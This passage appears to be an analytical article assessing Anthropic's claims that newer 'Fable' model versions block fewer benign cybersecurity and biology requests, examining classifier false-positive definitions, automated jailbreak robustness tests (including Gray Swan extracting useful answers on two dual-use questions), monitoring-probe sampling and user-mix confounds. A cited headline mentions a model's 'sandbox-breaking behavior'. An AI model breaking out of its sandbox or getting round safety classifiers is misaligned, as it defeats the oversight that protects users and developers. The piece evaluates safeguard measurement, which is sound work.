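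According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, and its safeguards respond differently to each. The company has used "false positive" in different ways. In June, it applied the term to benign requests blocked by the safety margin. In the September system card, it defines false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block", which could exclude requests that the margin blocks on purpose.

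The system card provides better evidence on misses than the August post does. Fable 5.1 kept a wide margin because of its greater hacking ability, and it was about as robust as Fable 5 against an automated attacker that could make up to 400 calls per attempt. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, ran another automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on two of the dual-use ones. These results make it less likely that Anthropic reduced interventions simply by letting more attacks through.

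The card's evidence on ordinary traffic is harder to interpret. For the tests on finding vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled traffic through its monitoring probes and had a language model grade it. The sample would therefore exclude any harmful requests the probes missed. To measure false positives on defensive work, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5. The card's text gives no sample sizes for either comparison.

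Fable 5.2 reduced blocks again, by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The September and November reductions in cybersecurity can't reliably be combined into a total fall since the earlier Fable 5 safeguards (compounding them gives 84%), because the September figure covers sessions in Claude Code, while the November figure covers blocks in Claude Code and two other products.

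Block rates can also fall because the mix of users has changed. In the extreme version of the invented example, 1% of conversations are about biology and produce all the false flags. If half of the biology users gave up on the service, its false-positive rate would fall by almost half with no change to the guardrail. Perla's account suggests that some of Claude's users were at least considering alternatives.

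Scoring the same stored requests with the old and new safeguards avoids this problem. The system card's test on defensive coding comes closest, because its requests came from people using models with lighter restrictions, who had less reason to stop asking.
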